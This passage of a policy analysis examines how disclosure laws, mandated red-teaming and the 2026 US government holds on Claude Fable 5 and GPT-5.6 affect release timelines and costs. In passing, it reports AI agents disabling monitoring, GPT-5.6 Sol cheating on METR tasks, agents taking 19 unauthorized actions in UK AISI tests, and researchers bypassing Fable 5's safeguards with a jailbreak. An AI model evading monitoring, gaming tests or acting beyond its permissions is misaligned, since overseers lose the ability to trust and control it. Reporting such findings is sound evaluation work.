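Releases have not visibly slowed either. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full version in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Anthropic's most recent gap between releases was 48 days, shorter than either gap between its Opus releases in 2025.

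That is weak evidence that the rules cause little delay, because release dates are too irregular to reveal a small one. The 2025 gaps at OpenAI and Anthropic given earlier were 28, 75, 98 and 111 days, with a standard deviation σ of about 37 days. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a difference of d days between two averages takes about 16σ²/d² observations in each group. Detecting a five-day delay would take more than 800 releases before the law and as many after it. Even a 20-day delay would take more than 50 on each side.

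Other changes could also hide a delay. AI progress sped up in 2026, so the gaps between releases might have shrunk further without the law. Companies also had three months between the governor's signature and the start date to do the initial paperwork, and the cost of that work would not appear in 2026. If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI may have saved time by leaving out part of what it had promised. Compliance can also cost a company money in salaries and legal fees without delaying any release.

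State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said in February that it was too early to judge the law's effectiveness, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Ten months of releases by a few companies is still too little evidence to determine what the law costs.

### Lawsuits, leaks and conflicting laws

In a joint letter to the legislature, three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that SB 53 could expose a developer to a $1 million fine for a paperwork error. They asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes and argued that a company may not know all the facts of an incident within 15 days. The final law has no correction period, but it allows developers to amend an incident report later. It also exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, and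 its maximum fine is a tenth of what an earlier draft proposed.

Developers face legal risk even without a disclosure law. In a letter after the Hugging Face hack, a group of State attorneys general (2026) told OpenAI that it might have violated consumer-protection and privacy laws. California sued the company in November for unfair competition and public nuisance, claims that existed long before SB 53. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, court orders, and any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

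The lawsuit gives some support to the critics because it shows how published safety information can become evidence. California's attorney general argues that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive, and cites the company's own report that its agents had disabled monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A law that requires more public statements gives prosecutors more to compare with a company's conduct. For an honest developer, the main burden is careful drafting, though that can be substantial when a lawyer must approve every sentence about an uncertain risk.

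The business groups' letter also warned that criminals or foreign governments could steal the risk summaries that developers send to the state. SB 53 exempts those summaries from public-records requests and limits access to officials who need them. An earlier draft would have required companies to publish their internal assessments, so the amendments reduced this risk considerably. A theft from the state could still be expensive, and no estimate includes that cost.

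Complaints about conflicting state laws often rely on figures that aren't specific to frontier AI disclosure rules. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) cites an industry estimate that compliance adds 17% to the cost of AI systems, and a figure of nearly $16,000 a year for small businesses. The 17% refers to AI systems in general, and the $16,000 to California's privacy and cybersecurity rules. The article's main example is a hiring tool that has to satisfy different anti-bias rules in California, Colorado and New York City. These differences burden companies that make or use such tools, but they are little evidence of what SB 53 costs.

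Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, focused more on frontier developers. They argued that AI bills in states such as California and New York risked imposing national costs that far outweighed any local benefit. They wrote before either state's frontier law was final, and the final laws are much alike. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, says the California, New York and Illinois laws appear to be deliberately coordinated. Even *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, the think tank that published the chatbot estimates, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point".

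A company that writes its framework for California can therefore reuse most of it in New York. Reporting every incident within New York's 72 hours would also meet California's usual 15-day deadline, but California requires a report within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Complying in Illinois will cost more because its law requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (KPMG, 2026), and they can't meet that requirement by reusing paperwork.

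## How much time and money does required red-teaming take?

Testing is more likely than paperwork to delay a launch, because developers have to run some of the tests on the finished model. The time it takes is a bigger problem than the money. One estimate puts the cost of a good set of evaluations at $235,000, and ten times that would still be little more than 1% of what Google reportedly spent training Gemini. METR spent two weeks testing one OpenAI model, and EU guidance suggests about four weeks. A shortage of evaluators or finding a serious fault can add much more time.

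### The steps of a test campaign

Red-teaming is one part of a longer testing process that starts well before the model is finished. According to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic tests several snapshots, or saved versions, during training. It then bases its risk assessment on the version it plans to release and the trend across the earlier ones.

| Step | What happens | Can it run alongside other work? |
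|---|---|---|
| Access | Testers get a near-final model, often with its safeguards removed | Yes, during late training and launch preparation |
| Automated tests | Software gives the model many tasks and scores the results | Mostly, but the final version needs its own run |
| Expert probing | Specialists try to get dangerous help from the model | Mostly, if an earlier snapshot is similar enough |
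| Fixes | The developer retrains the model or adds filters | Launch preparation can continue, but the launch has to wait |
| Retesting | Testers repeat the affected tests on the changed model | No, because the changed model has to exist first |
| Decision | Managers approve the launch, or ask for more tests or stronger safeguards | No, but it can be quick if the results are clear |

Testers want a version without safeguards because, when a model refuses a dangerous request, they can't tell whether it could have helped. OpenAI gave METR (2026) the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a version without safeguards, and access to the model's raw reasoning. Different groups can also test a model at the same time. Before launching GPT-5, OpenAI had outsiders assess GPT-5's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive people, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks.

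Expert probing takes the most organizing because someone has to recruit the specialists and schedule them. Anthropic's experts generally used an earlier snapshot of Mythos 5.1, which kept most of that work out of the final weeks. The company may skip trials with human participants for a model that doesn't advance the frontier. But early testing is useful only if the snapshot resembles the finished product. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reported in April 2025 that a former OpenAI employee called testing intermediate versions bad practice. OpenAI replied that the intermediate versions were nearly identical to the final models.

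The decision step used to matter mainly for the public launch. Under the policy in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model also needs a safety review before employees can use it for practical work, so a slow test could delay internal deployment too. OpenAI adopted this policy itself, so estimates of a future law's effect should include any resulting delay in the baseline.

### What a late change does to the schedule

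METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025, shows how a late change can disrupt testing. METR received an early version on 4 November and a newer one on 7 November. On 11 November it learned that the newer version was final. The next day it learned that a bug might have distorted that version's results, and that it should ideally rerun the tests.

After that warning, METR had about two days to collect most of its published results and write a preliminary report, which it sent to OpenAI on 14 November. The earlier work was still useful, because METR had gone through the early version's failures by hand and found seven faulty tasks in its own test suite. METR published the report on 19 November, 15 days after first getting access.

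The evaluation also took up OpenAI's time. METR sent a list of questions about the model's training on 5 November and got answers to the most critical ones five days later. OpenAI's legal and communications staff then had to approve the report before publication.

METR's log doesn't record whether any of this delayed the launch. But the bug could have taken up more time under a strict rule. If a law required a full two-week evaluation of the exact version going on sale, a change on the last day would add two weeks because the evaluation would have to start over. If the law required testers to repeat only the affected tests, the same change might add a few days.

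### What the tests cost

The $235,000 estimate comes from *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* (Wilson, 2024). It is 0.12% of Gemini's estimated training cost of $191 million, or 0.3% of GPT-4's $78 million. Wilson, who was arguing for mandatory testing, called the figure "back-of-the-napkin math" and didn't break it down. Both models date from 2023, when testers usually asked a model a question and scored its answer. Newer models can work for hours as agents, which makes each test longer and more expensive.

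Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives costs for several agent tests.

| Test | What the price covers | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | One agent doing a set of general assistant tasks | Up to $2,829 |
| MLE-bench | One agent spending 24 hours on each of 75 machine-learning competitions | $5,500 |
| PaperBench | One agent trying to reproduce 20 research papers | $9,500 |
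| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine models taking nine benchmarks once | $40,000 |
| The same leaderboard, run eight times | Nine models taking nine benchmarks eight times | $320,000 |

Testing a model on the leaderboard costs about $4,400 for a single run and $36,000 for eight. Evaluators need repeat runs because agents' results vary from one run to the next. On one benchmark, an agent's success rate can fall from 60% in a single run to 25% when it must succeed eight times in a row. These tests measure general ability, so their cost only indicates what similar tests for dangerous abilities might cost.

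Long tests are getting more expensive because newer models make better use of extra time. Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. METR let GPT-5.1-Codex-Max use up to 32 million per attempt, its highest cap until then, but saw little benefit beyond 5 million. At $15 per million, the input price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, 5 million tokens cost $75. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has since found that recent models can make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger in cyberattack tests. The $75 attempt would then cost $750 to $3,750. A low cap saves money, but UK AISI warns that it cuts off the longest tasks first and can make a model look less capable than it is.

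Trials with human experts are expensive per hour but usually small. In one of Anthropic's exercises, five biologists with PhDs worked with language-model experts for 16 hours. If each biologist had one partner, the exercise took 160 hours of work, which would cost about $24,000 at the $148 hourly consultant rate used earlier for privacy assessments. Top specialists may charge several times as much, and the developer also has to pay for recruitment and independent graders. Another Anthropic test compared a model with 57 people skilled in both biology and machine learning, but the company can reuse their scores when it tests later models.

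Building the tests also takes time. UK AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* reports that its first test suites took thousands of hours of work, after which it could run several evaluations at once. Test suites need replacing when models outgrow them. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. The model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted it as success. METR considers neither figure reliable. Replacing outgrown tests repeatedly takes time and money, much of it from evaluators rather than the developer whose model they are testing.

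Even so, Wilson is probably right about the money. A campaign costing $2.35 million, ten times the original estimate, would be 1.2% of Gemini's training cost and about 0.2% of the $1 billion that Wilson expected a training run to cost by 2027. Hugging Face worries about the price of evaluation mainly for universities and public institutes. It calls the cost a "rounding error" for companies that spend $50 million to $100 million training a model.

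### How long evaluators get

A developer can shorten many automated tests by using more computers. MLE-bench takes 1,800 hours of computing, which is 75 days on one machine or one day on 75 machines, for roughly the same price. In July 2026, UK AISI ran a cyberattack test 122 times in four days, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Agents took 19 unauthorized actions during those runs, and the institute later tightened security around its evaluations. Building a secure test environment also takes time, but evaluators can do it before the next model arrives.

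Human probing is harder to speed up. The UK government reported in December 2025 that the time its testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. That is still less than a working day, but testers who haven't found one after a day can't tell whether the safeguards are sound or whether they should keep trying.

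Few public documents give the length of outside access, so METR's two-week log is unusually informative. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol and its pre-release checkpoints for deception and sabotage, but doesn't give its length. CAISI's total of completed assessments doesn't include their lengths either. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR also spent a month (16 February to 16 March 2026) studying agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. That review was not tied to any launch, so it could cover four companies without delaying a release.

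Testing times have varied widely even within OpenAI. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that the company tested GPT-4 for six months before its 2023 release but gave testers only days with o3 in 2025. People involved complained that testing had become less thorough and had too few resources, while OpenAI said automation had made it more efficient. The two periods may not be directly comparable. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said outside assessors had received early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates, so some probably started testing more than a few days before release.

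A rule requiring four weeks of tests would not have lengthened GPT-4's six months of testing. If testers had only one week with o3, the same rule could have added as much as three weeks.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice (Future of Life Institute, *Safety & Security Chapter*), developers should give internal and external evaluators enough time to design, run, debug and analyse their tests. The code's example of a suitable period for most risks and methods is at least 20 business days, or about four calendar weeks. That is twice as long as METR worked on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

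A four-week evaluation would delay the launch by only eight days if it ran alongside the 20 days of launch preparation assumed earlier. The Code reduces the work by letting developers reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate. It also requires every developer to examine four risks: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Testing for all four would take four weeks with a separate team for each risk, or 16 weeks with one team testing for each in turn.

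A developer can skip external evaluation for a risk if the new model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, and scores at most negligibly higher on relevant tests. A new flagship model would rarely qualify, but a cheaper or slightly revised version might. This makes repeated reviews less likely for companies that release an upgrade every month or two.

### Too few evaluators

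A four-week evaluation can cause a much longer delay if the evaluator is busy. Suppose requests arrive at random and one team handles them in order, spending S weeks on each. If the team is busy for a share ρ of its time, the average wait before an evaluation starts is ρS/(2(1 − ρ)). With four-week evaluations, the average wait is two weeks when the team is busy half the time, eight weeks at 80% and 18 weeks at 90%. When waits are long, adding a second team could save more time than shortening the tests.

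Developers can book ahead, so real waits should be shorter than the formula implies. But launches tend to bunch together, as when Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models on 22 September 2026. Several developers are also looking for the same experts at once because of the White House's year-end deadline for hiring auditors.

The US government's capacity to test models looks adequate only for a moderate pace of releases. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, or about 20 a year since its first agreements with developers roughly two years earlier. Five companies that each released a model every 90 days would need 20 assessments a year, and at one release every 48 days they would need 38. The count includes models that were already public, and it is only a rough guide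 to capacity because CAISI might have done more if developers had asked. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* adds that CAISI can now test in classified environments, which probably limits who can do the work.

Private evaluators are also scarce. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists six model reports that it produced in partnership with developers in 2025 and two in 2026. METR also carried out wider reviews of companies in 2026, so the lower number doesn't mean it did less work. It accepts no payment, which protects its independence, but a developer in a hurry can't pay it to hire more staff. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* argued in 2025 that governments were unlikely to meet the demand with their own testers. Scale AI sells testing services and would gain from a law requiring them, but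 the numbers at CAISI and METR support its point.

Europe may face the worst mismatch between the number of models to oversee and the staff available to do it. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed it would cover only five to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the EU's compute threshold within a few years, and wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. The unit competes for the same small group of specialists with UK AISI and the AI companies, which can often hire faster and pay more.

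The Code prevents this shortage from blocking a launch indefinitely. A developer that searches early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds no qualified outside evaluator may go ahead without one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when judging the risk. The developer can make the call during training, so the search need not add time. If a law required outside testing without such an exception, the few qualified evaluators would control when developers could release their models.

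Governments can also make testing take longer by insisting on going first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported in September 2026 that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. If each country's evaluation took two weeks, running them one after the other instead of at the same time would add two weeks. In October a UK minister announced that the institute would again get models before release, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

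### When a test finds something

Wilson concludes that testing is too cheap to slow innovation. Opponents of a mandate can accept the $235,000 figure and still object, because delaying or withholding a model after tests find a serious problem usually costs more than running the tests. OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reported, and Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its capabilities.

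Under the EU Code, a developer that finds an unacceptable risk must reduce it and then repeat the risk assessment. If each assessment has a one-in-four chance of finding such a risk, and reducing it and repeating the assessment takes 30 days, the expected delay is 30 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …), or 10 days. But three in four models would have no delay, and the rest would wait at least 30 days. A company planning a launch has to consider the longer delays as well as the average, particularly if a rival is only weeks behind.

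The critics are therefore right that the price of the tests is a poor guide to how long a mandate might delay a launch, but it would be wrong to blame the mandate for every delay after a failed test. OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, and no law required the company to hold it back. Outside testers can also find problems while they are still fairly easy to fix. Findings from UK AISI's earlier evaluations led Anthropic to change its safeguards, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. A testing law adds delay after a failed test only when the developer would otherwise have missed the fault or released the model anyway, and the law exists to prevent those releases.

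## What happened when the US government held back models in 2026?

In June 2026, US officials kept the newest models of two leading developers from the public, although Congress had passed no licensing law. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public about 13 days later than planned. These cases are the most direct evidence of how official control affects a frontier developer's schedule, but both happened before the government had settled how its reviews would work.

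| Model | What the government did | Who lost access | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Imposed export controls three days after launch | Everyone | 19 days (12 June to 1 July) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Imposed the same controls | All approved partners | 14 days for the first US organizations, longer for others |
| GPT-5.6 | Asked OpenAI to restrict the launch | Everyone except about 20 approved companies | 13 days (26 June to 9 July) |
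| GPT-6 Astra | Reviewed the model under a voluntary framework | Nobody, as far as is known | No delay known to come from the review |

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June, two months after Anthropic's Mythos Preview showed that a model could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyberattack skills. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

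The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for reviewing those models. Developers could give the government access for up to 30 days, and could work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who would get the model early.

Earlier drafts of the order were stricter. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that in May Trump abandoned a version with a 90-day window, and that an early draft would have made the review mandatory. The law firm A&O Shearman's briefing *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes the cut to 30 days as a compromise between the administration's national security and anti-regulation factions. Ninety days is half the roughly six-month US lead over China. It is also longer than many gaps between flagship releases,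 so a developer's next model could have been ready before the review of its previous one ended.

The 30 days count back from the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public launch. If a developer gave the government access for 30 days and then gave its partners access for another 14, the public would get the model 44 days after the government did. If the developer had already planned the two weeks of partner access, the government's 30 days would delay the public launch by at most 30 days.

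Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in that section authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. But section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of these, its power to control exports, ten days later.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. US officials had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

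The government's directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not immediately and reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for all customers that day. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

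Anthropic objected that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that other models on the market could do what the researchers had made Fable 5 do. It later tested several weaker models, both its own and competitors', and reported that the second objection was correct. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government has not published a competing assessment.

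The models came back in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide on 1 July. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited a little longer.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a technical change and four commitments that accompanied the return. The technical change was a new filter, which Anthropic trained while working with the government and which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The company also promised to:

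- give government testers earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them;
- tell officials quickly about serious ways around its safeguards, and let them test the fixes;
- create teams for joint security research and provide a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research;
- work with other developers towards a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

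Some of this continued nearly two years of cooperation with federal testers, so not all of it should be counted as a new burden. The filter also made the service worse for users, which a count of lost days leaves out. It flags harmless requests more often during routine coding, and Anthropic sends those requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days some users were complaining that the model had become worse at coding and refused basic biology questions.

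The directive probably accounts for nearly all of the 19 days, because Fable 5 was already on sale and Anthropic could have added a filter without withdrawing it. The directive covered only foreign nationals, but US users also lost access because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart. A developer that could verify nationality might be able to keep serving US customers under a similar directive. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need such checks.

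### The staged release of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was off the market, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked the company to release the model first to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

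OpenAI complied, and on 26 June it gave GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies, each of which the government had to approve. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and knew it might have to stagger the release, but it had not expected such strict limits, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

CAISI then ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Late on 7 July, the company announced that it would launch the model publicly. It did so on 9 July, as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported. That was 13 days after the limited release.

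The best evidence that the request caused the delay is a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the day of the limited release. He called it "bad news" and wrote that the company had been planning an open launch. But OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) also gives the company's own reasons for a phased release, including uncertainty about how people might use a much more capable model. If OpenAI would have spent a few days on a limited preview anyway, the request added less than 13 days.

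The government had access to GPT-5.6 for about six weeks, including a month of previews. Only the last 13 days visibly delayed public release, because the earlier weeks overlapped with OpenAI's own testing and launch preparation.

The additional testing may also have improved the model. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reports that Altman did not explain what the changes were. Without those details, we cannot tell whether the 13 days prevented any harm, or whether OpenAI could have made the same changes after launch.

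### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). It presented the framework to selected companies on 4 August but did not publish it. The companies could not scan or photograph the final version and have had to rely largely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). What the public knows about the contents comes mostly from people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

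The fullest account is Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). It describes these terms:

| Subject | Reported term | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks | What counts as state of the art, or as a national security risk |
| Open models | Exempt, with an explicit statement that the framework does not restrict them after release | How officials would treat a model before its developer releases the weights |
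| Review period | 30 days before release | Whether a review can end early, or run over |
| Access during the review | Limits on employees' access, high-security storage and detailed access logs | Which employees, and whether they could use the model for research |
| Who reviews | Officials from several parts of the administration | Who has the final word |

The limit on employee access could matter most for the speed of development, but its reported wording is ambiguous. It may stop a developer's researchers from using their own new model for 30 days, which would delay internal deployment by a month. Or it may only keep unneeded staff away from the copy that the government is testing, in which case it may have almost no effect on research.

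Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were as close to release as possible. This makes the results more relevant, but the 30 days delay release more than they would if companies submitted an early version.

The review exempts open models, and China's leading developers mostly publish their models' weights, so it slows only the US side of the race with China. One source told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to stay in the US government's "good graces" and that "China doesn't care about that" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

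Secrecy makes it harder to plan for a review. Companies outside the meetings do not know what would bring a future model into the framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that critics fear officials may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right has asked the White House to publish the framework. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked among other things whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

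### Which later models went through the review?

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported that in early September Altman called the model's review a "productive process". He had good reason to be polite, because he was speaking at a G20 meeting where he also appeared on stage with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department had imposed the controls on Anthropic.

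OpenAI released Astra to approved business users on 3 September, exactly 30 days after the White House meeting, so a full 30-day review under the finished framework would have had to start that day. The review either was shorter or began almost immediately, perhaps under the informal arrangements that OpenAI had used for GPT-5.6.

Altman also said the release had taken longer than the company hoped, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 astra model with cyber guardrails*. OpenAI had itself paused some internal work on Astra in August to add stricter safeguards, so his remark is not evidence that the review delayed the release. The two causes may have overlapped, and no public timetable separates them.

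Even less is known about other models. Neither the government nor a developer has to disclose that a review took place or what it found, according to CBS News. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 in November, and its June commitments suggest that US officials saw both beforehand. The White House also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until US authorities had finished their reviews, which suggests that such reviews had become routine by September. No developer is known to have blamed a late release on the framework since August. But companies that depend on officials' goodwill might not complain in public, so their silence is weaker evidence than it would be under a published law.

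### Is this de facto licensing?

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the fullest case that the government's interventions amount to licensing. The liberal think tank argues that the administration now controls the standards that new models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them. It says the export controls on Anthropic showed every other developer what might happen if it ignored a request. OpenAI accepted restrictions on GPT-5.6 two weeks later.

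Before the government had held back any model, Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* predicted that participation in the voluntary framework might be "closer to de facto mandatory in practice", because refusing could bring national security scrutiny and damage a company's reputation. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute also warned beforehand that officials could use the order against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in such a conflict. The Defense Department had labelled it a supply-chain risk in February, after the company refused to provide a version of its model without limits on its use for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

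The White House denies that it licenses models. After Axios reported that OpenAI had received a "green light" for GPT-5.6, an official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models (Axios, *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). The official pointed to the clause in the June order that rules out mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also describes the order as stopping short of formal licensing or preclearance.

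The denial is accurate about the order, but "de facto licensing" seems a fair description of how GPT-5.6 reached the public. Fortune reported that OpenAI said it had received a green light from government leaders. The government also approved each of the early customers, which is hard to reconcile with a process in which companies make every decision.

It fits the Fable 5 case less well. A licence is granted before release, but Anthropic didn't need one to launch Fable 5. The government used a binding legal power to restrict the model once it was already on sale, much as a regulator might order a recall. The think tank portrays the administration as punishing companies that don't comply with its requests, but Anthropic is not known to have refused one before the launch, and it had let officials test the model's safeguards. The later restrictions on OpenAI also make it less likely that the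 administration was simply targeting Anthropic.

If a developer declined a review and released its model anyway, that would settle the question. Doing so is legal under the June order but would be illegal under a licensing law. No leading developer is known to have done it, and since June each has had to consider that the Commerce Department might respond with export controls.

Neither company objects to government testing in principle. In its June statement, Anthropic supported a power to block unsafe models if it came from a statute with a transparent and fair process. OpenAI wrote that government control over access should not become the long-term default, because it keeps useful tools from ordinary users and people defending computer systems. The bills now before Congress would replace some of this informal power with written rules, which could make waits more predictable but not necessarily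 shorter.

### How much time did the holds cost?

The two holds overlapped, so adding the 19 and 13 days together would exaggerate the effect on the public. Users had no access to Fable 5 from 12 June to 1 July, and GPT-5.6 had been in its limited preview for five days when Fable 5 returned. The public had neither of the two new models for 19 days, whereas without the government's intervention it would have had at least one throughout.

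The release delay was about a tenth as long as the six-month US lead over China, but neither company lost the abilities its models already had.

The holds disrupted companies' planning more than their length suggests. Anthropic had a few hours between receiving the directive and switching off its best models, and nobody could tell customers when the models would be back. OpenAI spent a month in discussions with officials and still misjudged how strict the limits would be. A company can prepare for a known 30-day wait by submitting its model earlier or booking its advertising later, but it can do little about an order that arrives on a Friday evening after the launch, especially when it has already tested the model with the same government.

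Anthropic warned in June that applying the Fable 5 standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments", but developers released several stronger models over the following five months. Either officials did not apply that standard consistently, or developers found ways to satisfy it. Two holds are too few to estimate how often another might occur.

No one has directly measured whether the holds slowed research. The clearest way they could have done so was through the Fable 5 directive, which stopped Anthropic's foreign employees from using the company's best models at work. It is not public how many employees this affected or how much they relied on those models instead of older ones. Both companies also assigned technical staff to work with the government, and some of those staff might otherwise have been improving the next model.

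Other work continued. Anthropic launched a cheaper model, Claude Sonnet 5, as the controls ended, according to Baran, although most of its training probably took place before the directive. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 56 days after the public launch of GPT-5.6, compared with gaps of 28 to 111 days between upgrades at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. A development delay of a week or two is still possible, but the 56-day gap makes a delay of several months unlikely.

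Anthropic's promise of computing power could affect development for longer than the withdrawal itself, because the promise has no stated end date. Anthropic has disclosed only that the amount is "significant". If it is 1% of the company's capacity, the effect on development would be hard to detect, but 10% could noticeably slow some projects.

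## Does China's approval system slow its developers?

China has required official approval for public chatbots and similar services since August 2023. The process probably delays a developer's first launch in mainland China by two months or more. But it has little effect on research, and leading developers show little sign of waiting for approval before releasing each new model.

### What needs approval

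Article 17 of the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) covers services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. Their providers must carry out a security assessment and file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) reports that in practice these requirements apply to every AI service open to the public, including chatbots, image generators and access through programming interfaces.

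Article 2 exempts companies and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A developer can therefore train a model, let its own researchers use it and sell it abroad without filing. The draft SAFE AI Act, by contrast, covers internal deployment. Apps that run on an already approved model only need to register with a local office.

The text of the Measures reads more like a registration rule than a licensing law. Article 17 relies on an earlier filing procedure for recommendation algorithms, which gave providers ten working days after launch to file. But officials began accepting generative AI filings only once they were satisfied with the model. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a ChinaTalk account by Bit Wise based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024, reports that two leading scholars disagreed about whether this amounted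 to licensing. The lawyers' accounts suggest that it was de facto licensing, at least for consumer services, because officials tested public-facing models before launch and could keep them offline.

Companies that ignore the rules risk fines and removal from app stores. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly AI digest from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that the first phase of a 2026 enforcement campaign dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products. Some of these products may have broken content rules rather than skipped approval.

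### How an application works

Generative AI products need two filings, as the lawyers Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, explain. The second is much harder.

1. The developer completes the older algorithm filing, which is largely a formality. It can take up to 40 working days, according to the consultancy AppInChina's *What is China's AI Algorithm Filing?*
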